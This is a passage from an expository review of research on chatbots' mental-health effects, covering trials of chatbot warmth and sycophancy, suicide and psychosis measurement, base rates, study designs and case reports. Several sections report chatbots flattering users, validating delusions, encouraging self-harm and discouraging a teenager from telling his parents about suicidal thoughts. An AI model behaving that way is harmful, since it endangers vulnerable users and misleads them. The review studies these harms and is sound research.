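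Researchers can instead give everyone a chatbot and randomly assign people to versions that behave differently. Everyone then has a similar daily task, nobody is put on a waiting list, and people often can't tell which version they have, so their expectations differ less. However, this design only measures how the versions compare with each other. If one version makes people 0.1 SD lonelier and another makes them 0.3 SD lonelier, the first will look better by 0.2 SD, although it does harm too. Detecting that harm would require a further group without a chatbot.

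### Voice, text and topic

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person both a way of talking to the chatbot (typing, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, non-personal or open). People with personal or non-personal topics got a prompt each day, and the rest could talk about anything. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

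The paper's two versions describe the effect of these conditions differently. In the March 2025 version, voice initially seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but its advantage faded at high levels of use. Personal topics slightly increased loneliness and tended to lower dependence. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The revised wording is current; it appears on MIT's page for the paper, and Kirk and colleagues cite the revised paper with a date of October 2025. The change matters because the earlier claim about voice depended partly on how much people used the chatbot, which they chose for themselves.

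The revised result does not rule out effects of voice or topic. If the groups were equal in size, about 327 people used each mode, and about 109 were in each of the nine combinations of mode and topic. Without adjusting for starting scores, a comparison of two modes could then reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 SD or more.

Fang and colleagues also found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The researchers did not assign the extra use, so self-selection could explain the worse outcomes. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not rule this out, because someone whose marriage broke down in the second week might both talk to the chatbot more and end the month lonelier.

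The same applies to the finding that people who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more socially attracted to it, were more dependent on it. In its companion study of conversation logs, OpenAI could observe heavier use but couldn't assign it either. Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing the amount of use by randomly assigning the length of a break from AI. A trial could also assign daily limits of, say, 5, 20 or 60 minutes.

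In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined another outcome in the same 981 people. Before and after the month, participants reported whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the daily conversations turned personal. Because the researchers assigned topics, this shift is better evidence of an effect than the link with heavy use, although people in the open-ended group decided how personal to get.

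Shi and colleagues found a similar shift in two experiments with five-minute conversations. About 70% of people who had shared an emotional experience with an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had shared it with a human stranger. The difference appeared even among people who had asked for a human. However, a stated preference for AI doesn't show that people lose friendships, and the month-long trial detected no effect of the assigned topics on contact with real people.

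### Warmth in five doses

Kirk and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, varied the degree of a single chatbot behaviour. They did this with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's activations at one layer. Activations are the long lists of numbers that represent text inside the model, which transforms them layer by layer before it produces a reply.

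To find the right numbers, the team collected pairs of replies to the same message. One reply sought a relationship through humour, claimed feelings, personal disclosures or signs of caring about the user. The other was formal and impersonal. Training produced a vector that made the first kind of reply more likely when added and less likely when subtracted. The researchers could then set the dose with a multiplier, λ:

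steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers used steering doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, the model (the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1) behaves normally. Written instructions can also make a chatbot warmer, but the steps between levels of warmth are less even, and users can talk the chatbot out of following the instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

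Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation, which put about 400 in each dose group. Their weekday conversations lasted five to ten minutes. Researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss emotional topics or debate UK policy, and to use a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or did not. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

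A *dose-response curve* shows how an outcome changes as exposure increases. Here, engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI company in future all rose to a peak at the moderately warm dose of 0.5, then fell. At 1, the chatbot's displays of emotion and claims of lived experience may have put people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the discomfort that nearly human robots can cause.

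A trial with only two versions could easily miss such a peak. If attachment averaged 40 at a dose of 0, 46 at 0.5 and 42 at 1 (invented figures), a trial comparing only doses 0 and 1 would show a 2-point difference and miss the 6-point rise at 0.5. The curve also means that toning down an effusive chatbot might make users more attached to it.

To compare real products with the doses in the trial, the researchers had an AI model grade 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by almost a point a year, and the median 2025 model matched a dose of 0.27. That dose is on the rising part of the curve, but the position of the peak is approximate because the trial tested no doses between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1. With groups of 400, it could also reliably detect a difference between the effects of two doses only if that difference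 was about 0.2 SD or more.

### Liking falls while wanting grows

The warm versions' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points to 4 because their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Over the 19 sessions after the first, these changes narrowed the gap by 6.8 points (0.36 × 19). People found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout, so they had tired of the warm manner rather than the advice.

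The team measured "wanting" mainly with a weekly question about feeling sad that the conversations were over. Sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. By the end of the month, people with the warm versions rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people with the cold ones. Discussing emotional topics instead of policy raised this rating by 7.5 points. A single session had no clear effect on the rating a month later.

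People may exaggerate or play down their feelings in a questionnaire, so the researchers added a *goodbye test*. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so those who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. The 44% who said goodbye averaged 66 out of 100 on sadness at parting, compared with 36 for those who finished at once.

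Some people probably said goodbye only out of politeness. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% did so after one conversation. The test also didn't distinguish the warm versions from the cold ones on average, because many people said goodbye to the coldest chatbot too. Of the people who did, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Goodbyes are therefore more informative when researchers compare their rate with the rate after one session, or combine them with the sadness ratings.

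The warm versions did not measurably improve health over the month. The researchers combined standard scales into one score for emotional health, mainly depression, anxiety and wellbeing, and another for social health, which covered loneliness and social connection. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health, with a margin of 0.05, and 0.04 SD for social health, with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.10. The average volunteer is therefore unlikely to have gained or lost much. Mood immediately after a conversation was 2.5 points better with the warm versions, but that benefit shrank over the weeks.

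Talking with a chatbot about their emotions for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than debating policy with it did.

### The number needed to harm

Averages can hide people whose responses change in different directions, so Kirk and colleagues fitted two trend lines for each person. One tracked liking, using the daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and the other tracked wanting, using the weekly sadness question.

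| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They called the pattern of falling liking and rising wanting a sign of dependency forming. To express how much warmth increased it, they used the *number needed to harm*, the number of people who must be exposed for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

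The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Warm versions multiplied the odds of the dependency pattern by 1.28. A risk of about 21% with the cold versions fits the published results, and the calculation then runs as follows:

- The odds with a cold version are 0.21 ÷ 0.79, or 0.266.
- With a warm version they are 0.266 × 1.28, or 0.340.
- That corresponds to a risk of 0.340 ÷ 1.340, or 25.4%.
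- The difference is 4.4 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.044 is about 23.

For every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one, one more shows the pattern. When people who had both a warm version and emotional topics are compared with people who had neither, there is one more for every 11. The odds ratio for that second comparison was 1.70, which is consistent with a rise from about 18% to 27%.

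Both numbers are imprecise. With about 800 people in each group, the 4.4-point difference has a margin of error of about 4.1 points, so the true number could be as low as 12 or well over 300. For the combined condition, the range is roughly 7 to 30.

### Whether the pattern amounts to dependence

In this calculation, "harm" means that a person's sadness at parting rose while their liking fell. Someone whose sadness rose from 5 to 8 out of 100 while their liking fell from 80 to 78 would fit this pattern, but someone whose sadness stayed at 90 throughout might not.

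Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. If someone's ratings were 30, 30, 30 and 40, the best-fitting line would rise by 3 points a week, even though nothing changed until the final week. The statistical model also pulls each person's slope towards the average slope, which was positive, so someone whose sadness never changed would usually count as wanting the chatbot more. These errors affect the warm and cold groups alike, so they don't explain the difference between them, but they make 23% a poor estimate of how many people were becoming dependent.

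The pattern doesn't include impaired control or neglect of other parts of life, which dependence scales try to capture. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement also fades in good human relationships while attachment deepens, but they worry because the growing attachment came without better health. Dolan describes a review that found no proof of a distinct behavioural addiction to chatbots, which is another reason to treat the pattern as an early warning, not a diagnosis.

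The setting also limits the results. Participants were recruited through Prolific and earned £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing each week, so their regular attendance isn't evidence that they wanted to talk to the chatbot. They talked for a few minutes on a schedule, whereas Owen talks for three hours when he can't sleep. Short, scheduled sessions could miss harms that take hours to develop, as well as benefits for someone who has nobody else to talk to at four in the morning.

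The team also didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions. It recruited both groups from the same pool, but in separate studies. This weakens the claim that repeated use doubled the odds of a goodbye, as well as a comparison of emotional health, but it doesn't affect the comparisons between doses. People who debated policy for a month had slightly better emotional health than people who had a single session, by 0.09 SD, while those who discussed emotions for a month were no different. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity more than a direct harm. That is reasonable, but a month of paid daily routine could also have helped the policy group.

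### Separating warmth from agreement

Warm chatbots also tend to be agreeable. When Kirk and colleagues raised the dose from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trial, the model's score on tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 37% to 89%. People may have become attached because the chatbot was friendly, because it took their side, or both.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied how much a chatbot agreed with users while keeping the instructions about tone the same. They assigned 1,364 US adults to a chatbot that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. To make the neutral version, the researchers had to run each reply through a second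 step that removed affirming phrases. This is consistent with research cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), in which several language models gave more sycophantic advice than people did.

People with the agreeing chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, or 0.20 SD lower), but they spent no less time with others. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. A study that measured only hours of contact would have missed this change, which might precede a loss of contact or lead to nothing.

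Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating. The researchers also chose dilemmas in which agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and agreement may have a smaller effect in everyday conversation. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 55% wanted to continue with the agreeing one. A developer that selected versions by users' first preference would therefore tend to choose the agreeing style, just as one that tested first impressions would favour Kirk and colleagues' warm versions.

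### Repeating the trials with lonely or ill people

Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects on their main outcomes were stronger in people with weaker social networks. That is mildly reassuring, but a general-population sample contains too few severely isolated people to establish whether they are affected more strongly.

A repeat should therefore recruit lonely people, or patients with a confirmed diagnosis, from the start. If the risks were the same as in Kirk and colleagues' trial, detecting the rise from 18% to 27% would take about 335 people per group, or 420 with 20% dropout. Detecting the smaller rise, from 21% to 25.4%, would take about 1,440 per group, well above their 800. If warmth had the same relative effect (an odds ratio of 1.28) in people with a starting risk of 40% instead of 21%, the number needed to harm would fall from 23 to 17.

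The versions should cover the range already found in real products, for example doses of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. These doses are closer together than the warm and cold versions were, so the differences will probably be smaller and the groups will need to be larger. For people at risk of psychosis, the researchers should first find a way to make the chatbot warmer without making it more likely to agree with the user, since it may then endorse a delusion. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which outside researchers have only for openly released models. A developer can also steer its own current product.

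Trials should run for at least six months and let participants talk to the chatbot whenever and for as long as they like. Minutes of use is then a valid outcome. If a group randomly assigned a warmer chatbot talks to it for longer or later into the night than the other group does, the warmth is the likely cause. Researchers should also ask about failed attempts to cut down, missed duties and contact with friends. Clinicians who don't know which version each person had should interview a subgroup.

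To separate growing attachment from sadness about the study ending, researchers could end access on randomly chosen dates and compare people about to lose the chatbot with people who have months left. They could also randomly assign some people from the same pool to have no chatbot, which would replace the comparison between two separate studies.

Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm, which they used only for technical problems, and explained the research to everyone at the end. Lonely or ill participants would need the fuller safety protocol described for other trials, with a clinician on call. They would also need a gentler ending than a notice that the servers are about to shut down. For example, they could have several weeks' warning, a gradual reduction in access and a call from a person after the last conversation.

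## Measuring suicide, self-harm and psychosis

Crisis outcomes are too rare for most trials to detect, and a participant who has a crisis may be in hospital, or dead, when the next questionnaire arrives. Researchers therefore need clear definitions, records that continue after a participant stops answering, and far more participants.

### From thoughts to deaths

Suicidal outcomes vary in severity, and each level of severity needs its own instrument or record. The same is true of psychosis, though it has fewer levels.

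| Outcome | Instrument or record | Who or what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of death or suicide | PHQ-9 item 9, Columbia scale | People who hide such thoughts or develop them later |
| Plan and intent | Columbia scale, highest severity scores | People who act with little planning |
| Attempt | Columbia scale, questions on behaviour | People who have left the study |
| Hospital-treated self-harm | Emergency and hospital records | People who never seek care, and often the person's intent |
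| Death by suicide | Death register with cause of death | Deaths where the intent was unclear |
| Unusual experiences that may precede psychosis | Screening questionnaire | People who don't recognise their experiences in the questions |
| Psychotic episode | Clinical interview, psychiatric records | People outside psychiatric care |

The Columbia scale is a structured interview in which five yes-or-no questions give a severity score from 0 (no suicidal thoughts) to 5 (a specific plan and the intent to act on it). Other questions cover how often the thoughts come and how long they last. The interviewer also distinguishes suicide attempts from preparations for an attempt and from self-injury without any wish to die.

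The scale describes a person's state better than it predicts what they will do. Lindh, Waern and colleagues (2018), in *Short term risk of non-fatal and fatal suicidal behaviours*, interviewed 804 Swedish adults after an episode of self-harm and searched their medical records for the next six months. In that time, 165 of them (21%) made an attempt, and ten people died by suicide. At one cut-off on the total score, the scale flagged 69% of those who went on to make an attempt, but also 46% of the others. So about 28% of the people it flagged made an attempt, not much more than the 21% in the whole group. Most of these patients had severity scores near the maximum, so the scores did little to distinguish between them.

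Item 9 of the PHQ-9, on thoughts of death or self-harm, is quicker to ask but misses most later attempts. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* (2024), Tsui, Ruiz and colleagues followed 130,028 American outpatients aged 12 to 17 for a year after screening. Hospital codes showed a first suicide attempt for 549 patients (0.4%), and 68% of these had reported no such thoughts on item 9. Some may have hidden their thoughts, but others may have had none when screened, since half of the attempts came more than 172 days later.

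A change in suicidal thoughts may not carry over to attempts, and a change in attempts may not carry over to deaths. There may be more than 20 attempts for every adult who dies by suicide, according to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. A chatbot that made it easier for people to admit to suicidal thoughts could raise their questionnaire scores while lowering their risk of an attempt. Studies should therefore report each outcome separately and not describe a fall in suicidal thoughts as lives saved.

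Screening for psychosis can also flag too many people. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, gave 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 a 21-item questionnaire on unusual experiences and the distress they cause. It placed 28% in the elevated-risk group, far more than will ever develop a psychotic disorder. Among participants who had used generative AI, 22% of those at elevated risk used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest. As with loneliness, a single survey can't show whether the frequent use or the unusual experiences came first.

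### How many people a study needs

If *p*₁ is the risk in the comparison group and *p*₂ the risk among chatbot users, the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference requires this many people in each group:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.84 is 2.8², from the rule used for the cohort and the trials above. For a doubling of the yearly suicide rate from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0003 ÷ 0.0001², or about 235,000 people per group.

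| Outcome | Change in risk | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide within a year | 10 to 12 per 100,000 | 4.3 million |
| Suicide within a year | 10 to 20 per 100,000 | 235,000 |
| Hospital-treated self-harm within a year | 0.2% to 0.4% | 11,700 |
| First recorded attempt within a year, at Tsui and colleagues' rate | 0.42% to 0.84% | 5,600 |
| Attempt within six months of an earlier episode of self-harm | 20% to 30% | 290 |

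The number of events matters more than the number of people. With 235,000 people per group, researchers would expect about 24 suicides in one group and 47 in the other. A study of people who have recently harmed themselves would record events much faster, so 290 people per group could be enough. But its results would apply to patients already known to be at high risk, and a chatbot might affect someone with no history of self-harm quite differently.

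A large sample doesn't remove self-selection. A study of 235,000 users who chose the chatbot because they were already in distress would give a precise but wrong estimate of the chatbot's effect.

### Suicides that would happen anyway

News reports of people who died after talking to a chatbot raise the question of how many users would have died by suicide without it. The latest world rate from the World Health Organization is 8.9 per 100,000 people a year, for 2021 (IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025)). For a chatbot with 800 million weekly users, about the size of ChatGPT in late 2025, the expected number is:

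800,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 = 71,200 suicides a year

That is nearly 1,400 suicides a week. If users open the chatbot three days a week, about 30,500 of these people each year would have used it on the day they died, even if it had no effect on anyone. The true number of suicides depends on users' ages, countries and health. A rate of 5 per 100,000 would mean 40,000 a year, and a rate of 15 per 100,000 would mean 120,000.

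A list of deaths therefore can't show that the chatbot raised the suicide rate, and a short list can't show that it is safe. If the chatbot raised or lowered its users' risk by 1%, about 700 more or fewer people would die each year. Either change would be about the size of the fall in the world rate between 2019 and 2021, from 9.0 to 8.9. According to JCOTS, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025. That number depends on how many families found the conversations and went to court, so it could be five whether the chatbot had caused or prevented hundreds of deaths.

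The same reasoning applies to psychosis. If we assume a round figure of 25 in every 100,000 people having a first psychotic episode each year, about 200,000 of the 800 million users would have one by chance.

An individual case can still justify a change to the product. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old who died by suicide after a chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. A developer can see that such a reply is dangerous without knowing the chatbot's effect on the suicide rate.

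### Designs for rare events

The most direct approach is *record linkage*, in which users agree in advance to let researchers match their account data with hospital and death records. Researchers can then learn what happened to users who stop answering questionnaires or die. A separate body can do the matching, so that the company never sees the health records and the hospital never sees the chats. If a company invited 2 million users and 5% agreed, researchers could follow 100,000 people. At the rates above, they would expect about 200 cases of hospital-treated self-harm a year, enough to detect a doubling, but only about ten suicides. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the company should publish anonymous usage totals for both groups.

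Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford are preparing a smaller version, in which they plan to compare psychiatric patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records (UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*). This could show how conversations changed as people became ill, but not how often chatbot users become ill, because everyone in the study is a patient.

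In a *case-control study*, researchers start with people who have had a crisis and compare their earlier chatbot use with that of similar people who have not had one. This design needs far fewer participants than a cohort study. Suppose 15% of the comparison group talked to a chatbot about their feelings in the month before a chosen date. If such use doubles the odds of hospital-treated self-harm, about 26% of the people who harmed themselves will have used a chatbot this way. Detecting that difference takes about 400 people, 200 in each group, while a cohort study would need 23,400 to detect the same doubling.

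Comparing people who had a crisis with similar people who did not is fair only if researchers collect and read both groups' chats in the same way. After a death, relatives may search every message for a harmful reply, while nobody examines the chats of a similar person who is alive. The people assessing the chats should therefore not know which ones came from someone who had a crisis, and researchers should remove the final messages if they would reveal this. Donated chat histories are better evidence than memories, because someone recovering from a crisis has good reason to look for an explanation, which may affect what they remember.

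A *self-controlled study* includes only people who have had a crisis and compares each person's periods of high and low use. Like the within-person comparisons of loneliness, this removes the influence of anything constant about a person. Suppose 300 people needed hospital treatment for self-harm during a year in which each had 10 weeks of heavy chatbot use and 42 weeks of lighter use. If use made no difference, about 58 of the 300 episodes would fall in heavy-use weeks. If 90 did, there would be 9 episodes per week of heavy use (90 ÷ 10) and 5 per week of lighter use (210 ÷ 42), so the rate would be 1.8 times as high during heavy use.

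That ratio doesn't show that the chatbot caused harm, because a bad week can increase both chatbot use and risk. Owen talks to the chatbot most when he can't sleep, and he might have harmed himself in such a week anyway. Researchers can check for this by calculating the same ratio for something else he does when he can't sleep, such as watching videos. If it is also about 1.8, the chatbot probably added little to his risk. Outages and updates can serve as natural experiments too. Researchers should be wary of comparisons with the weeks after a crisis, because the crisis also changes later use, for instance when a hospital takes away a patient's phone.

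Psychosis is harder to study this way because it rarely has a clear starting date. Someone becoming manic may sleep two hours a night and send thousands of messages, so heavy use may be an early symptom. Researchers should test whether use rose before the first signs of illness, not merely before hospital admission.

Researchers can study deaths through a *structured review*. Two reviewers separately read the medical records and any available chats, and interview relatives using a fixed set of questions. They record when suicidal thoughts first appeared, what other pressures the person faced, how the chatbot replied, and whether it directed the person towards help or away from it. Using the same form to review deaths among people who did not use chatbots would show how common those other pressures were in that group.

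### What patient records have shown

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark, by a group led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard. The group looked for notes from September 2022 to June 2025 that contained "chatbot", "ChatGPT" or common misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two assessors judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The main problem was delusions in 11 of these 38, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and an eating disorder in five. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

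The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, but this is not the rate of harm. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and only 0.2% of patients had a note that mentioned one, though actual use was surely far higher. In an American Psychological Association survey, as many as 77% of US psychologists said their patients used AI (Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*). Østergaard calls the Danish cases the tip of the iceberg, and he may well be right that cases were missed. But some of the 38 might have deteriorated without a chatbot, and Østergaard attributes part of the rise in notes mentioning chatbots to greater awareness among staff.

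A larger American study followed in October 2026. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only the 73 patients who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder and whose notes mentioned AI.

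| What the notes described | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| AI as part of a delusion, with no documented chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Ordinary use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The researchers conclude that people in early psychosis may be especially vulnerable. That is plausible, but doctors also tend to take a fuller history at a first episode, so they may be more likely to ask about chatbots and record the answer. A first episode also doesn't imply that the person was previously well. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis worsened, 24 had already had outpatient treatment. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

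Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. That period makes up 57% of the time studied, so an even spread would put about 16 cases in it. Growth in chatbot use and in doctors' awareness could explain the excess as easily as the model itself.

The 28 patients are 0.013% of everyone in mental health care at the centre. Bergson and colleagues say this converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But neither figure confirms the other, because they differ fivefold and measure different things. The first is based on patients' notes over three years, and the second on users with worrying conversations in a single week.

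Both hospital studies would have been more informative if staff had asked every patient the same few questions about chatbot use at admission. Staff could then have counted the chatbot users who did not get worse.

### Clinicians' accounts and case reports

In January 2026 The New York Times published accounts from more than 100 American therapists and psychiatrists of their patients' chatbot use. Most of the effects they described were negative, but they also mentioned benefits such as practising social skills (Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026)). More than 30 described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts, according to Maryland Foundation for Psychiatry's *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots*. Clinicians with a striking case are more likely to talk to a reporter, so these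 figures don't mean that 30% of all clinicians have seen an emergency. One forensic psychiatrist in California did give a denominator, saying that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she had assessed for violent felony charges in the previous year.

The same patient can also appear in several sources. A Vanderbilt psychologist told the newspaper about seven patients, some or all of whom may be among the 28 in the hospital's records. The newspaper's account of a health worker who believed her dead brother was communicating through a chatbot closely matches a published case report. Anyone adding up cases from newspapers, journals and lawsuits has to check for duplicates first.

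*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who developed delusions. Her chat logs recorded the chatbot validating and encouraging her delusion, so the evidence for this doesn't depend on her memory. But she was also taking prescription stimulants and had slept very little, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Her delusions cleared with hospital care and antipsychotic medication, then returned three months later.

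Other reports have the same strengths and limits. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose log of thousands of messages began three months before her parents took her to an emergency department. The chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers, but she was also ill with a fever and cold symptoms and had gone a week without sleep. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors, not the main cause. Logs like these can establish what happened first and how a chatbot responded to a delusion, but not whether the person would have become ill anyway.

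### What court cases can add

The parents of two American teenagers who died by suicide, Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, have alleged that chatbots worsened or encouraged their children's suicidal thoughts (*AI driven psychosis* (2025)). Lawsuits like theirs can produce evidence that researchers cannot compel. A court can order a company to hand over complete conversations, internal safety test results and messages in which staff discussed known problems. Witnesses testify under oath, and each side's experts can challenge the other side's account of the death.

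A lawsuit initially contains only one side's allegations, often with the most damaging messages selected from many months of conversation. Many cases settle before a court decides what happened, and a settlement may keep the documents secret. Researchers should separately record what a family alleges, what the full logs show and what a court has found.

Courts decide whether a company is responsible for particular deaths, while epidemiologists estimate whether its chatbot changes the suicide rate. A court could rightly hold a company responsible for one death even if its chatbot lowered the suicide rate overall. Nor would winning every case show that the chatbot was safe, since it could still have raised the rate slightly. Court documents are most useful to science in structured reviews of deaths that also include cases that never led to a lawsuit.

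### Counting prevented crises

When a chatbot helps prevent a crisis, there is usually no hospital record, news report or lawsuit, so the evidence comes mostly from people's own accounts. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. The researchers emailed a random selection of the app's users in late 2021 and paid each participant $20. Thirty participants (3%) wrote, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

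These accounts deserve the same weight and caution as a family's belief that a chatbot contributed to a death. The survey had no comparison group and left out anyone who had given up on Replika within a month or had died. Nobody can know whether the 30 would otherwise have attempted suicide. The paper's summary also refers to halted suicidal thoughts, which are less severe than an attempt. But more than 30 people may have had this experience, because the researchers did not ask everyone directly. In 2021, Replika used scripts by clinical psychologists and referred users to crisis services when it detected certain keywords, so the result may not apply to current companions.

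*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* surveyed 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% of whom said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. A balanced survey would ask everyone whether a chatbot conversation had ever made them more likely to act on thoughts of self-harm and whether one had ever made them less likely to, then check some of the answers against the chats.

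A chatbot's advice to call a crisis line is not enough to show that it prevented a crisis. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, none of whom reported calling a line that the chatbot had suggested. They also found no study that had followed young people over time to see whether chatbots changed their suicide risk.

A better test would compare people who attempted suicide with people who had equally severe suicidal thoughts but made no attempt. Emergency departments and crisis services could recruit both groups, once they were safe, and ask what they did and whom they talked to in the hours beforehand. If chatbot conversations were more common among those who made no attempt, that would be evidence that the conversations were protective, provided the groups were otherwise similar.

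Researchers should look for both benefit and harm even when the total number of cases barely changes. Suppose that among a million users, 2,000 would need hospital treatment for self-harm in a year without the chatbot. If it prevents 30 of these cases and causes 20 others, the total falls to 1,990, a change too small for any realistic study to detect. By reading the conversations from both kinds of case, researchers might learn which replies helped and which did harm. A developer could then try to avoid causing the 20 cases while still preventing the 30.

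## Estimating risk from conversation logs

Chatbot companies hold the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, including many who would never join a study. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the first large log-based estimate of how many users show signs of a crisis. It reports the share of users who show each sign in a given week and the share of messages that contain it. Platformer converted the user rates into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

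| Possible sign | Weekly users | Messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |

For suicide, the user rate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people show more than one sign, so the share with at least one is between 0.15% and 0.37%. OpenAI described the figures as initial estimates that might change materially as its methods improved.

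### From conversations to a rate

A company that wants to know what share of its weekly users show signs of suicidal intent could proceed as follows:

1. Write the definitions. The company has to decide how to treat a novelist's suicidal character, a joke, a worry about a friend and an attempt ten years ago. Anthropic has a self-harm classifier that also flags fictional scenarios. That is sensible when a flag only brings up a banner with helpline details, but it would inflate an estimate of how many users are suicidal. OpenAI sets out its definitions in detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, and reviews them with outside mental health experts.
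2. Have clinicians label examples. At least two should label each conversation separately, then discuss their disagreements and revise the definitions. For rare signs, simple percentage agreement is misleading. Two clinicians who each flagged a random 1% of conversations would still agree on 98% of them.
3. Build the classifier. The company can train a program on the labelled examples or give a language model written instructions. To save money, a cheap model often discards irrelevant conversations before a better one reads the rest.
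4. Test it on new examples. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged.
5. Sample the traffic. The company should choose users at random, in every language, and run the classifier on everything they wrote that week. Choosing conversations at random would over-represent people who have many of them.
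6. Count users as well as messages. A message rate can fall because distressed people have started asking about recipes too.
7. Correct the count for the classifier's errors, and publish a range.

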